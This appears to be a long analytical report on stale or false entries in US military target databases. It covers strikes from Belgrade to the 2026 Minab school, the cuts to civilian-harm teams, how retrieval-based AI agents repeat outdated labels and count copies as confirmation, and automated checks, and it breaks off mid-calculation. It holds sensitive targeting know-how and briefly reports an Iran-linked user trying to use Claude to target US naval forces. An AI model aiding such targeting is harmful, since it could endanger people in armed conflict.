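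Khan and her colleagues obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 of these credible incidents and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found both the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

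| Factor | Pentagon's assessments | Sites the reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Failure to notice civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of incidents, nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |

The categories overlap because one strike can involve several failures, and the numbers of cases are small. Four percent of 216 is about nine cases, and if the 17 percent refers to the 35 incidents with witnesses, it is about six. The reporters also could not choose sites at random, because they needed places they could reach and people who remembered the strike.

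The Pentagon's 4 percent figure is almost certainly too low. In the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two, relying mostly on video. If the people who ordered a strike had misread the scene from the air, reviewers watching similar footage could easily make the same mistake.

In January 2017 a planned strike in Mosul on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters killed 16 people in three civilian homes. Reviewers saw no dead civilians in 82 seconds of footage and rejected the report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper. Until then, its figures did not count the strike as a misidentification or any other kind of incident.

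Lewis and a colleague had predicted in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that, with few troops on the ground, the military would probably undercount misidentifications. The Afghan figure doesn't necessarily apply to Iraq and Syria, because the Afghan cases included shootings at checkpoints and on patrol. For the air war, 17 percent is a better estimate than 4 percent, but it is rough. Khan also found that misidentification was as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in urgent ones.

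### Why no public figure exists for wrong records

After the Belgrade bombing, Hamre told Congress that the process for locating targets had worked for 99.9 percent of them, since staff had identified the wrong building for only one of about 900. That figure covers only known errors. He also sorted the campaign's 30 incidents of unintended damage by cause. In ten, the weapon hit its target but also killed civilians. Human error led to the wrong target in three others, and equipment failed in two. He counted the embassy separately, and 14 incidents were still unexplained. Wrong targets accounted for at least 4 of the 30 incidents, or 13 percent. If all the unexplained incidents also involved wrong targets, the share would be 60 percent.

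Counts like these begin with reported harm, so they miss a false entry in a target database if nobody attacks the place or if the bombs hit an empty building. Outsiders don't know how many entries the database contains, and Khan found that the military's forms for assessing civilian casualties had no specific boxes for the factors behind an error. Counting strikes based on stale records would require reading the files one by one, and many are incomplete.

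The Pentagon could measure the error rate by drawing 400 entries at random and comparing each with a recent image and a source that did not supply the original entry. The result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, and the Pentagon could publish it without naming any site. It may already have measured the rate in secret. Even a low rate would matter in a large campaign, because a list of 1,000 targets with a 1 percent error rate would contain about ten wrong places.

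The age of target records is a poor measure of how often they are wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Most factories and barracks probably still had the same use after that time, but no one has published how many had changed.

### What became of the promises after Belgrade

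Hamre suggested in 1999 that target folders should explain how analysts had found a location, with stricter standards for city offices than for refineries. He considered the no-strike list sound in principle but said the databases behind it were not kept up to date. He promised specific recommendations later that summer and pledged that the system would change.

Public evidence of what changed after the Belgrade strike is mixed. By 2018, US doctrine required certified analysts to measure aimpoints, which should rule out the street-number method used to locate the Belgrade target. The Kunduz hospital was on the no-strike list a year before it was attacked in 2015, so the failure there was in delivering the information.

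But reviewers can remove a place from the no-strike list by mistake. In February 2017 the military took a hospital in Mosul off the list because it believed civilians had left and only the Islamic State used the building. A week before the strike, analysts examined pictures of children there and decided that attacking at night would reduce the risk. Khan reports that the strike killed four civilians and injured six.

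In March 2017, strikes on four supposed Islamic State sites in Tabqa, Syria, killed at least ten civilians. The intelligence on two of the buildings came from single reports that were months old. The file for one of them included a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence that the group was the only user, but commanders still approved the strike. Nine years later, CNN's sources described officers setting aside warnings about old Iranian records.

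Database upkeep seems to have improved least. The Decoder reports that GAO criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, and that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes upgrades that were years overdue.

### MARS, the delayed replacement

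The Defense Intelligence Agency is developing MARS to address the upkeep problem. In November 2023 the agency's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, expected a first working version in spring 2024 and the full system in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In October 2024, Defense One reported that MARS was still awaiting approval to run on the SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. Katherine Bukolt, who managed the programme, later told Defense Daily that MARS would be complete in early 2026 and that the agency would then retire the MIDB.

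In June 2026, four months after the Minab strike, The Decoder still described the MIDB as the central database, heavily dependent on manual entry, and said the change was years behind schedule. The dates officials gave from 2023 onwards had slipped by only about a year, but officials may have postponed the project before then.

The agency says MARS will automate routine work and give analysts more time. This should help with the neglect that Tenet described after Belgrade. But analysts will still have to decide whether a source is valid. One analyst told AFCEA, a military communications and intelligence association, that analysts constantly have to recheck their sources for errors.

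In the Minab case, both the MIDB and MARS carried warnings that data on Iranian sites were out of date, according to Mail.ru's *CNN*, a Russian summary of the American broadcaster's report. If that is right, the new system could already flag records that needed checking, but commanders could still approve a strike before anyone had checked them.

### Civilian harm teams and the 2022 plan

After the inspector general's findings on the Kabul strike, CIVIC (2021), a group that works to protect civilians in war, pointed out that investigators had found the same problems for twenty years. It urged the Pentagon to issue a long-awaited instruction on civilian harm.

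Defense secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It provided for specialist staff at military commands and for "red teams" like the one the inspector general had recommended after the Kabul strike. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued an instruction that made much of the plan standing policy. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the plan was meant to work in any operating environment. This was a demanding aim, since much of the experience behind the plan came from Afghanistan, where staff could often watch one site for days.

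The civilian harm mitigation teams mapped civilian life around targets, estimated who would be there and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

GAO found that some officials carrying out the plan did not know what would count as improvement, and officials in one part of the department did not know its ultimate goal. GAO suggested setting performance goals and measures for the remaining work, which the Pentagon expected to continue through 2025. Without such measures, it is hard to say how many errors the teams prevented.

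Better evidence comes from earlier work in Afghanistan. From 2009 CNA helped the NATO-led force track the share of operations that harmed civilians. When that share rose in January 2011, analysts reported the causes to headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the share fell again. CNA found that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year of the first changes. Lewis saw no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in casualties among the force's own troops.

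These results support collecting data and acting on it, but they don't show that a civilian harm team would catch false entries in a target list. The changes in Afghanistan were mostly to rules, training and tactics. CNA had also helped design the measures it was judging.

### The cuts under Hegseth

Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the civilian harm staff across several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, according to the Los Angeles Times. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials involved in the Minab investigation said that commanders had also chosen not to involve the remaining staff in planning. A larger team might therefore not have seen the target either.

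Hegseth argues generally that restrictive rules of engagement hamper soldiers and that the military should concentrate on lethality. By that reasoning, the teams should be cut because commanders and their lawyers already have to protect civilians, and another group of reviewers takes time and can discourage justified attacks. Duplicated work is a real drawback, especially in the first hours of a war. But Lewis's findings from Afghanistan are evidence against the idea that protecting civilians must weaken the force. Lawyers also rely on the description in a target's folder when they review it, so a team that independently examined the surroundings would not have been duplicating their work.

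The Minab provisions in the 2026 defense policy bills would force the Pentagon to release its report. The report could show whether the missing staff mattered, but the provisions would not restore their jobs. Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### Would a team have caught a known error?

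According to the Los Angeles Times account of the Minab investigation, it is unclear whether a civilian harm review would have raised questions about the school. Four of the earlier cases suggest that the answer depends on the kind of error.

| Strike | What a team could have found | What else had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | An embassy at the site, from the diplomatic list or US officials who had visited | Someone had to ask who used that building, not only where the procurement office was |
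| Kunduz, 2015 | A hospital about 400 metres from the intended target | The warning had to reach a crew already in the air |
| Kabul, 2021 | An aid office at the second compound | The map of aid offices had to exist already, and the strike cell had to consult it that afternoon |
| Minab, 2026 | A school, from its website or a recent satellite image | Someone had to examine the building instead of accepting its label |

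Minab was the strike where a review would have been most likely to catch the error, because the target was a fixed building, the planners had days, and anyone mapping civilians around a base would look for schools. But a mapper who trusted the database might have treated the whole compound as military and searched only outside its walls. Other staff had reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the record.

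The number of staff also matters. At half an hour per target, ten people could have checked the first day's list in about 50 hours each. The one remaining member of Central Command's team would have needed about three months of full-time work.

A red team might have helped more in Takhar, where the error was about a man's identity. Its members could have asked what evidence showed that the phone had changed hands. Maps of schools and clinics would have helped little there.

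The teams could only advise, so even a correct objection needed someone with the authority to act on it. Vetting by the intelligence agencies was also optional. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether Central Command requested it. If it did, other agencies reviewed the file and missed that the listed naval facility was a school, and ten more people reading the same file might have done no better. If it did not, the military skipped a check it already had, and commanders could also skip review by a restored civilian harm team unless that review were compulsory.

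## How AI agents that retrieve military records can pass on their errors

An AI agent that relies only on a target's file to review it can repeat a wrong label, as could any number of human reviewers who read the same file. The agent may have less information than a person with the full folder, because the software that retrieves its records can drop the date, the source or an analyst's doubts.

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) describes the quality of the answer as closely tied to that of the retrieval, so an error can enter before the model starts writing.

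### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software extracts the documents' text and splits it into chunks, often a few hundred words long. It then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), splitting helps because a single embedding for a long document mostly reflects its main themes, so a search for one specific fact may miss it.

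When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and ranks the chunks by how closely they match. A common measure is cosine similarity:

```
similarity  =  (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)
```

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is a chunk's. The software multiplies the lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the arrows the two lists represent. The result is close to 1 when the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The model receives the few best matches, perhaps five, and writes its answer from them.

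Cosine similarity does not account for a document's age. If the question is what building 7 is for, "building 7 is a missile store" and "building 7 is a clinic" both match it well, and small differences in wording decide which ranks first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, storing the old and new versions together. A standard search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions.

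| Step | How a date, source or caveat can disappear |
|---|---|
| Ingest | The date is in a separate database field, and the software copies only the text. A store that nobody has connected is missing altogether |
| Split | "Single source, unconfirmed" is on page one, and the claim it qualifies ends up in a chunk from page three |
| Embed | The numbers mostly reflect the subject, so a year or a source's name changes them little |
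| Rank | Copies of one report take all five places, and the only dissenting note comes sixth |
| Answer | The model shortens "probable missile storage" to "missile storage" |

Staff who condense a target folder into a short brief lose caveats in much the same way. But they had the folder to consult, whereas the model never receives what the earlier steps dropped.

Developers can repair some of these losses. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes contextual retrieval, which adds information about the whole document to each chunk before the search. A chunk from page three could then carry the warning from page one, but the method can't supply a warning that the document lacks.

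### A hypothetical building with four agreeing documents

Suppose an agent has to describe building 7 on a naval base. The base and all the documents in this example are invented.

| Document | Description of building 7 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry, 2012 | Missile storage | A satellite image from that year |
| Target summary, 2016 | Missile storage | The database entry |
| Regional assessment, 2021 | "Continues to store missiles" | The target summary |
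| List of coastal sites, 2025 | Missile storage | The database entry |
| Analyst's note, 2020 | New street entrance, ambulances outside, probably a clinic | A newer image |

The analyst's note is in a system that the agent cannot search, much like the 2019 note about the Minab school. The agent finds the other four documents and answers, "Four sources agree that building 7 stores missiles." This is circular reporting, since only the 2012 entry is based on an observation. The phrase "continues to" makes it look as if someone checked the building in 2021.

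If the agent can see the documents' dates and which came from which, it could answer without retrieving anything else: "All four documents rest on one image from 2012, and none shows the building's present use." It still wouldn't know about the clinic, but a planner who read the answer would have a reason to order a new picture.

The false agreement also does harm if the agent later finds the note. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a label this old is still right. The agent wrongly treats each of the three derived documents as a new report that triples the odds, which raises them to 108 to 1. The note is 20 times more likely if the building has become a clinic than if it still stores missiles. After reading it, the agent still puts the odds at about 5 to 1 that the building stores missiles, when they should be 5 to 1 that it is a clinic.

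| Evidence the agent uses | Odds that it still stores missiles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 entry | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2012 entry and three copies, counted as independent | 108 to 1 | 99% |
| 2012 entry and the note | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 2012 entry, three copies counted as independent, and the note | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |

Connecting the agent to the missing data store would therefore not be enough. If it counted the copies as confirmation, it would read an accurate note about ambulances and still report a missile store.

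A second agent would add little if it searched the same files. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents sharing a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. It also found that models adopt an error from another source more readily when it matches an answer they already consider plausible. A missile store is very plausible on a naval base, so a second agent might readily accept that label even if it were wrong.

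### When the agent's answer becomes a record

An agent that can write to a database or a target folder may save its conclusion there, for example as "Building 7: missile storage, four sources, June 2026". The next agent will then find five documents, the four sources and the new entry. The new entry will probably rank high because it answers the same question in almost the same words. A rule to prefer recent documents, a seemingly sensible remedy for stale records, would put it first because it has the latest date.

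Records therefore need to show both when somebody wrote the entry and when somebody last observed the building. An agent that has only the first date can treat a 2012 observation as if it were made in 2026.

Civilian software already makes mistakes of this kind. Murshed tested Mem0, a program that stores facts for AI agents, and found that one version sometimes marked a fact as updated without changing its text. The top search result was labeled current for 91 percent of questions, but its text was current for 57 percent. Another program, Graphiti, usually marked an old fact invalid when a new one replaced it, but its default search did not use these marks. That search returned the current fact first 35 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a search that used them.

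An agent that can delete old entries may also delete ones that are still correct. Murshed rebuilt a published method in which a model rewrites or removes stored facts when new ones arrive. With a stronger model, the method ranked the current fact first for 95 percent of questions. With a weaker one, it also deleted unrelated facts, and for 13 percent of questions no version of the right fact appeared in the results. In a target database, a mistaken deletion could remove the entry that protects a hospital from attack.

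To replace an old fact, an agent must also recognize when two names refer to the same thing (entity resolution). When later statements used a shortened name, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard, a common matching method's success rate fell from 86 to 51 percent. The Kunduz hospital was on the no-strike list as "Kondoz Hospital", so an agent might not have matched an update under its more usual name to that entry.

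Once an error is in an agent's memory, the agent may have trouble tracing it. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to diagnose 247 wrong answers whose causes the researchers knew. At first, the model judged a third of them to be correct. When told only that its answer was wrong, it mostly blamed the answering step, and errors in writing the memory became its most common diagnosis only on the fifth attempt. A planner looking at a plausible label has no one to tell him that the answer is wrong.

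*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a more hopeful approach to the same problem. Its system writes its own reference pages, which can contain unsupported facts and contradict each other. The system keeps a log of recurring errors, turns each error into a rule for writing later pages, and repairs the affected pages. This could help when two pages contradict each other, but no page contradicts building 7's label.

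### Tests with outdated and conflicting documents

Researchers have mostly used everyday questions to test how models handle documents that disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used 500 ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born, where the answer depends on whether this is the basketball player or a professor of the same name. Each question came with five or six documents on average. Some supported a correct answer, and others were irrelevant or contained a planted falsehood. A model got credit only if it gave every correct answer and no false one.

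The best of three models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, did this for 32.6 percent of the questions when it read all the documents together. Giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate raised the score only to 34.4 percent. In a smaller test with two correct answers per question, accuracy fell by up to 8 percent as the number of documents supporting one answer rose from one to three. The models tended to drop the answer with less support, which in a target file could be a single analyst's note.

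In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers collected 458 questions with real search results, and annotators recorded why the sources disagreed. In 62 cases the reason was outdated information, for example on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the kind of conflict 65.3 percent of the time. The researchers also tested whether models responded appropriately, which for outdated sources meant preferring the newer ones. Responses improved by 24 points on average when models were told which kind of conflict they faced, so part of their difficulty was in recognising it.

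Showing dates is the simplest way to help a model pick out the current fact. In one of Murshed's tests, the statements were undated, and the current fact came first for 99 percent of questions, followed by older versions. Qwen 2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, answered 33 percent correctly. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, it answered 98 percent correctly, and GLM-4.6 rose from 68 to 96 percent.

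Warnings also help agents avoid outdated records. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) notes that labels such as "outdated" make a test much easier, and that removing one such label from an earlier benchmark cut accuracy by up to 14 points. According to CNN's sources, the military's systems contained alerts about old Iranian records. An agent could have used those alerts only if the retrieval software had passed them on with the text.

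Another test is closer to how planners work. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 long conversation histories in which a later remark implies that an earlier fact is no longer true. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The researchers then asked three kinds of question, and the table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models and memory programs they tested.

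| Type of question | Example | New remark concerns the same fact | New remark affects it indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Asks for help that depends on the fact | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan his bike maintenance? | 30% | 14% |

The drop from 92 to 30 percent matters most for targeting, because planners' questions usually contain the label. A planner who asks "Which munition suits the missile store at building 7?" has already assumed that the building is a missile store. A model that would have detected the ambulances if asked about the building's use may simply recommend a bomb. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information without being asked, according to Bloomberg's account of the Minab investigation,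 but the models in this test were weakest at that.

### Tests with copied reports

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models treat copies of a report as separate evidence. Four models were shown 80 false claims about invented people, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21 percent of the claims after one news report and 90 percent after three identical reprints from different outlets. Adding a note that the reprints all came from one wire story made little difference to Phi4's answers.

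Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, behaved differently, accepting 64 percent of claims after one report and 76 percent after three reprints, a difference that could be due to chance. With the note, it accepted none. A plain table listing the original source of each report, with no instructions, also cut its acceptance rate to 1 percent. But when the three reports were reworded, as derived military documents usually are, it accepted every claim. A note that they were rewrites of one story reduced this only to 36 percent.

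Software cannot easily tell from the text alone where a copied record came from. The researchers' copy detector, which looks for shared strings of words, recognised 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. An agent that summarises old records in its own words therefore makes the kind of copy that is hardest to detect.

The newest models reason very well about copied reports if told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), models estimated the probability of a hidden fact from six reports by two sources. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how far reports from one source depended on each other. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers.

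Both models did worse when told to count each source only once. They followed the instruction faithfully, and their estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Three satellite images from different days are three observations, even if they come from one satellite, while three documents that quote the same image are one observation. Starting from even odds, three independent reports that are each right 65 percent of the time raise the probability to about 86 percent, while one such report raises it only to 65 percent. An agent therefore needs to know whether its reports rest on separate observations, which it can't learn from a blanket rule.

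Within individual tests, newer and larger models made better use of dates and stated sources, though scores from different tests aren't comparable. They still make mistakes when the evidence is spread over several systems. In an example from *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a revised memo corrected one figure and added another, while a separate database still held an earlier value. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that evaluation, was asked for the added figure but gave the corrected one. That is a single case, and stronger models have come out since. But better reasoning can't supply a date that is missing from the entry a model receives.

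### How far these results apply to targeting

The percentages don't transfer to military use. Murshed included only facts that had changed in the test, while most old entries in a target database are probably still correct, so an agent that repeated them all would be right far more often than the models were. Some of the models were also small, and nobody outside the government can say how the software in military use selects and presents documents.

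The civilian tests are too easy in other ways. The current answer was almost always in the collection, whereas the note about Minab was reportedly in a separate system. The tests also consist mainly of text, but many of the cases in earlier sections depended on images. Military opponents may also plant false documents.

Intelligence reports have an advantage over web pages because they normally come with a date and a grade for the source. If retrieval software kept these fields, agents might do better with military files than with news articles. The same causes of error still apply to both, because similarity search ignores a document's age and copies of one report look like agreement between sources.

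### Language models in Maven and the Iran campaign

Officials have confirmed in general terms that the US military used AI in its campaign against Iran. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. The Pentagon's chief digital officer had publicly described what Maven does, but neither official's statement shows what a language model contributed.

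Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven incorporated Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. Two unnamed people familiar with the system said that Maven, with Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Claude was probably added to Maven in late 2024, the date given in Soha's *Quân đội Mỹ sử dụng Claude AI trong chiến dịch Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of the same reporting, though NDTV dates the two companies' partnership to November 2025.

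The description of the targets does not include the source of the coordinates. If Maven took them from a database and Claude only summarised or ranked the results, Claude could have passed on the military's errors. If Claude produced coordinates itself, it could also have introduced new errors.

Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The agencies had six months to remove it, so the military could keep using Claude in the meantime. In June, Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reported a senior Pentagon official's claim that the US had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the strikes.

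No published evidence shows that a language model read the Minab record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). He added that a human had made the final decision. That may well be true, but the human may have decided on the basis of a summary that repeated the old label. A log of the documents the software fetched for the Minab site, and of what it then showed to staff, would show how the error got through.

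Iran's side may also have used a language model for targeting. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* cites Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target US naval forces.

### The case for letting an agent read the whole folder

An agent could also make these errors less common. It can read everything in a target folder and follow every link, which staff preparing 1,000 targets in a few days will not do. The longest histories in Chao and colleagues' test each ran to 150,000 tokens, or roughly 110,000 words, which would take a person more than seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most of the obsolete facts when it was given the full history and asked about them directly. At Minab, several human reviews left the old label in place.

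This argument is strong when the evidence is in the folder and the agent can see its dates. In the hypothetical case, an agent could have traced the regional assessment back to the target summary and the 2012 entry, a tedious job that a tired analyst might skip. But every history in Chao and colleagues' test contained an obsolete fact, so the 92 percent figure doesn't show how often a model would wrongly doubt a correct fact. If an agent questioned half the target list, its warnings would soon be as easy to ignore as the alerts about old records.

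The benefit also depends on what staff ask the agent to do. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war. O'Connor also reports former officials' view that the software largely worked as programmed, while the people using it may have been unable to keep up. An agent that repeats a database label when a planner asks for targets is doing what it was built to do. To check the label, staff would have to ask a different question, such as who last observed the building's use and when, and someone would have to connect the agent to the system that holds the answer.

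## Automated checks for errors in target data

Software could automatically look up who last observed each site on a target list, and when, without a planner having to ask. Programmers can automate other checks, some with a few lines of ordinary code and some with image recognition or a language model. Each check compares a record with something else, so it catches only errors that make the two disagree.

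| Check | What the software compares | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | An entry with rules for valid entries | A position outside the war zone, a missing date | A valid position for the wrong building |
| Record age | The date of the last observation with a limit | A label that nobody has confirmed for years | A recent mistake |
| Image change | An old picture with a new one | New walls, gates or playgrounds | A change of use that leaves the outside alone |
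| Registers | The aimpoint with lists of schools, clinics and mapped places | A protected place at or near the aimpoint | A place that no register lists |
| Name matching | Names and identifiers in different files | One hospital under two spellings | Two men who use the same name and phone |
| Opposing argument | The case for the target with all other evidence | Documents that contradict each other | A fact in a system the model can't search |

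### Rules about format and age

The simplest rules reject impossible entries, such as a latitude with 75 seconds, or implausible ones, such as a target at the controller's own position. Rules can also make a field compulsory, such as one explaining how an analyst found a location. Hamre wanted such explanations after the Belgrade bombing.

Such rules do not catch false entries that are plausible. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) notes that statistical checks for outliers and broken relationships between columns flag structural anomalies well but often miss errors that depend on context. "Missile storage" is an ordinary value for a building on a naval base, so someone has to know the place to see that it is wrong.

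An age rule flags every old record, whether or not its label is wrong. Suppose one military building in 1,000 passes to civilian use each year, so about 1 percent of ten-year-old labels are wrong. If half of a list of 1,000 targets had records that old, the rule would raise 500 alerts, about five of them for real errors. With so few real errors, the rule works better for deciding which records analysts examine first, such as old records of buildings near homes or old records that another check has also flagged.

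### Comparing old and new images

A change-detection program aligns two images of the same place, corrects for differences in light and season, and marks the areas that still differ. Researchers often test such programs on LEVIR-CD, a public set of 637 pairs of Google Earth images from Texas in which annotators marked new and demolished buildings. Leading programs score a little over 90 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of real changes they find with the share of their marks that are correct. At Minab, however, the building remained, and the changes were to a wall, some entrances and the paint in the yard.

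No comparable public figure exists for the US military's comparison tools. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time. A Ukrainian drone maker told the newspaper that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of his targets because the enemy camouflages them. Both figures concern military objects. The Minab school was not camouflaged, so a program might have found its playground more easily than a camouflaged tank, but no one has published a test of this.

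The choice of the older picture is just as important. The old imagery reportedly used for the Minab strike already showed a school, so a program comparing it with a picture from February 2026 might have found little difference and raised no alert. To expose the error, the program would have needed the picture that analysts used when they first labelled the building, which was then still part of the base.

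Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they send the target for an automated comparison of satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. A reviewer with only the old record had little reason to, so the comparison was least likely to be run when the record was out of date, which is when it would have helped most.

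Running the check on every target would mean it no longer depended on someone suspecting an error. A list of 1,000 fixed targets requires only 1,000 pairs of images, whereas satellites produce far too much imagery for people to search in full. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures.

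Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible for a school with a website and a business listing, but only if someone had assigned a program to look. Albergotti also reports that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like the compound in Minab.

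### Registers and names

A program can look up each aimpoint in government lists of schools and clinics, business directories, and volunteer-edited maps such as OpenStreetMap. Someone has to decide how far from the aimpoint to search. The Minab school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to Military Times, while the Kunduz hospital was about 400 metres from the building the ground force meant to attack.

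Suppose a city has two schools or clinics per square kilometre, scattered at random. A search within 50 metres of each aimpoint would flag about 1.6 percent of targets, and a search within 500 metres would flag about 79 percent. The narrower search would have missed the Kunduz hospital. Staff could use both. A school or clinic within 50 metres would put the target on hold until someone explained the match, and one within 500 metres would go into the damage estimate and onto the crew's map.

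Registers and military databases often spell names differently. A matching program can count the letter changes needed to turn one spelling into the other. "Kondoz" becomes "Kunduz" with two changes in six letters, so a program that allows small differences can link the two names even though they would fail an exact match. For buildings, the program can confirm a doubtful match by checking whether the two entries have nearly the same position.

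Because people move, the program has to rely on match weights to link their records, and a high score can still join two men's files. A more useful check flags contradictions in a file that analysts have already merged, such as two birth dates or two locations at the same hour. In the Takhar case, Amanullah's trip to India would have set off such an alert only if the analysts had obtained his travel records.

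### Asking a language model to find the error

A language model can weigh evidence that no fixed rule covers. Staff could give it the target's file, the new images and any nearby places from the registers, and instruct it to make the best case that the site is civilian. The wording matters because, in the test by Chao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed obsolete facts much more often when the question did not assume they were still true. An instruction to argue against the target does not assume that its label is correct.

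Language models still miss errors in tables, the form that much of a target database takes. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) cites earlier work showing that flawed data substantially degrade models' analysis, and distinguishes discovering an error that affects the answer from handling it correctly. It reports that changes in presentation that don't alter the right answer can change whether a model discovers the error. A model might therefore notice an outdated label when the records are sorted by date but miss it when they are sorted by identifier.

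Staff could run the check several times with different layouts and act on any alert, but this would also raise the number of false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 5 percent of correct targets, and the runs err independently, three runs together will wrongly flag about 14 percent.

A language model that checks target data can also introduce errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) examines cases in which models misquote data they are given, and attributes many of them to the dense, repetitive structure of tables, which makes the right value hard to find and cite. For example, a model could report that analysts observed a site in 2025 when that date belongs to the row below. Ordinary code can catch this by comparing each quoted value with the cell it supposedly came from.

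A model told to object will also produce objections to almost any target. Its output is more useful as a short list of claims that a person can check, each with a dated image or a listing and address, than as a verdict.

One way to test such a checker is to plant errors in a database and count how many it finds, but the planted errors have to resemble real ones. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) reports that language models asked directly to produce errors in tables mostly make superficial changes to values, which do not reproduce the pattern of real data corruption. A checker that finds a swapped digit in a clinic's postcode may still miss that a building listed as a missile store has become a clinic.

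Records from real mistaken strikes, limited to the information available before each strike, would make a better test, but there are few of them. A model that caught the errors in 18 of 20 such records could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent.

### When two checks fail together

Suppose each of two checks misses 5 percent of errors. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same error 0.25 percent of the time. Usually some failures have a common cause, such as a wrong date that both checks read. Reliability engineers allow for this by estimating the share of failures that come from a cause that defeats every check at once. If that share is 30 percent, the calculation is:

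```
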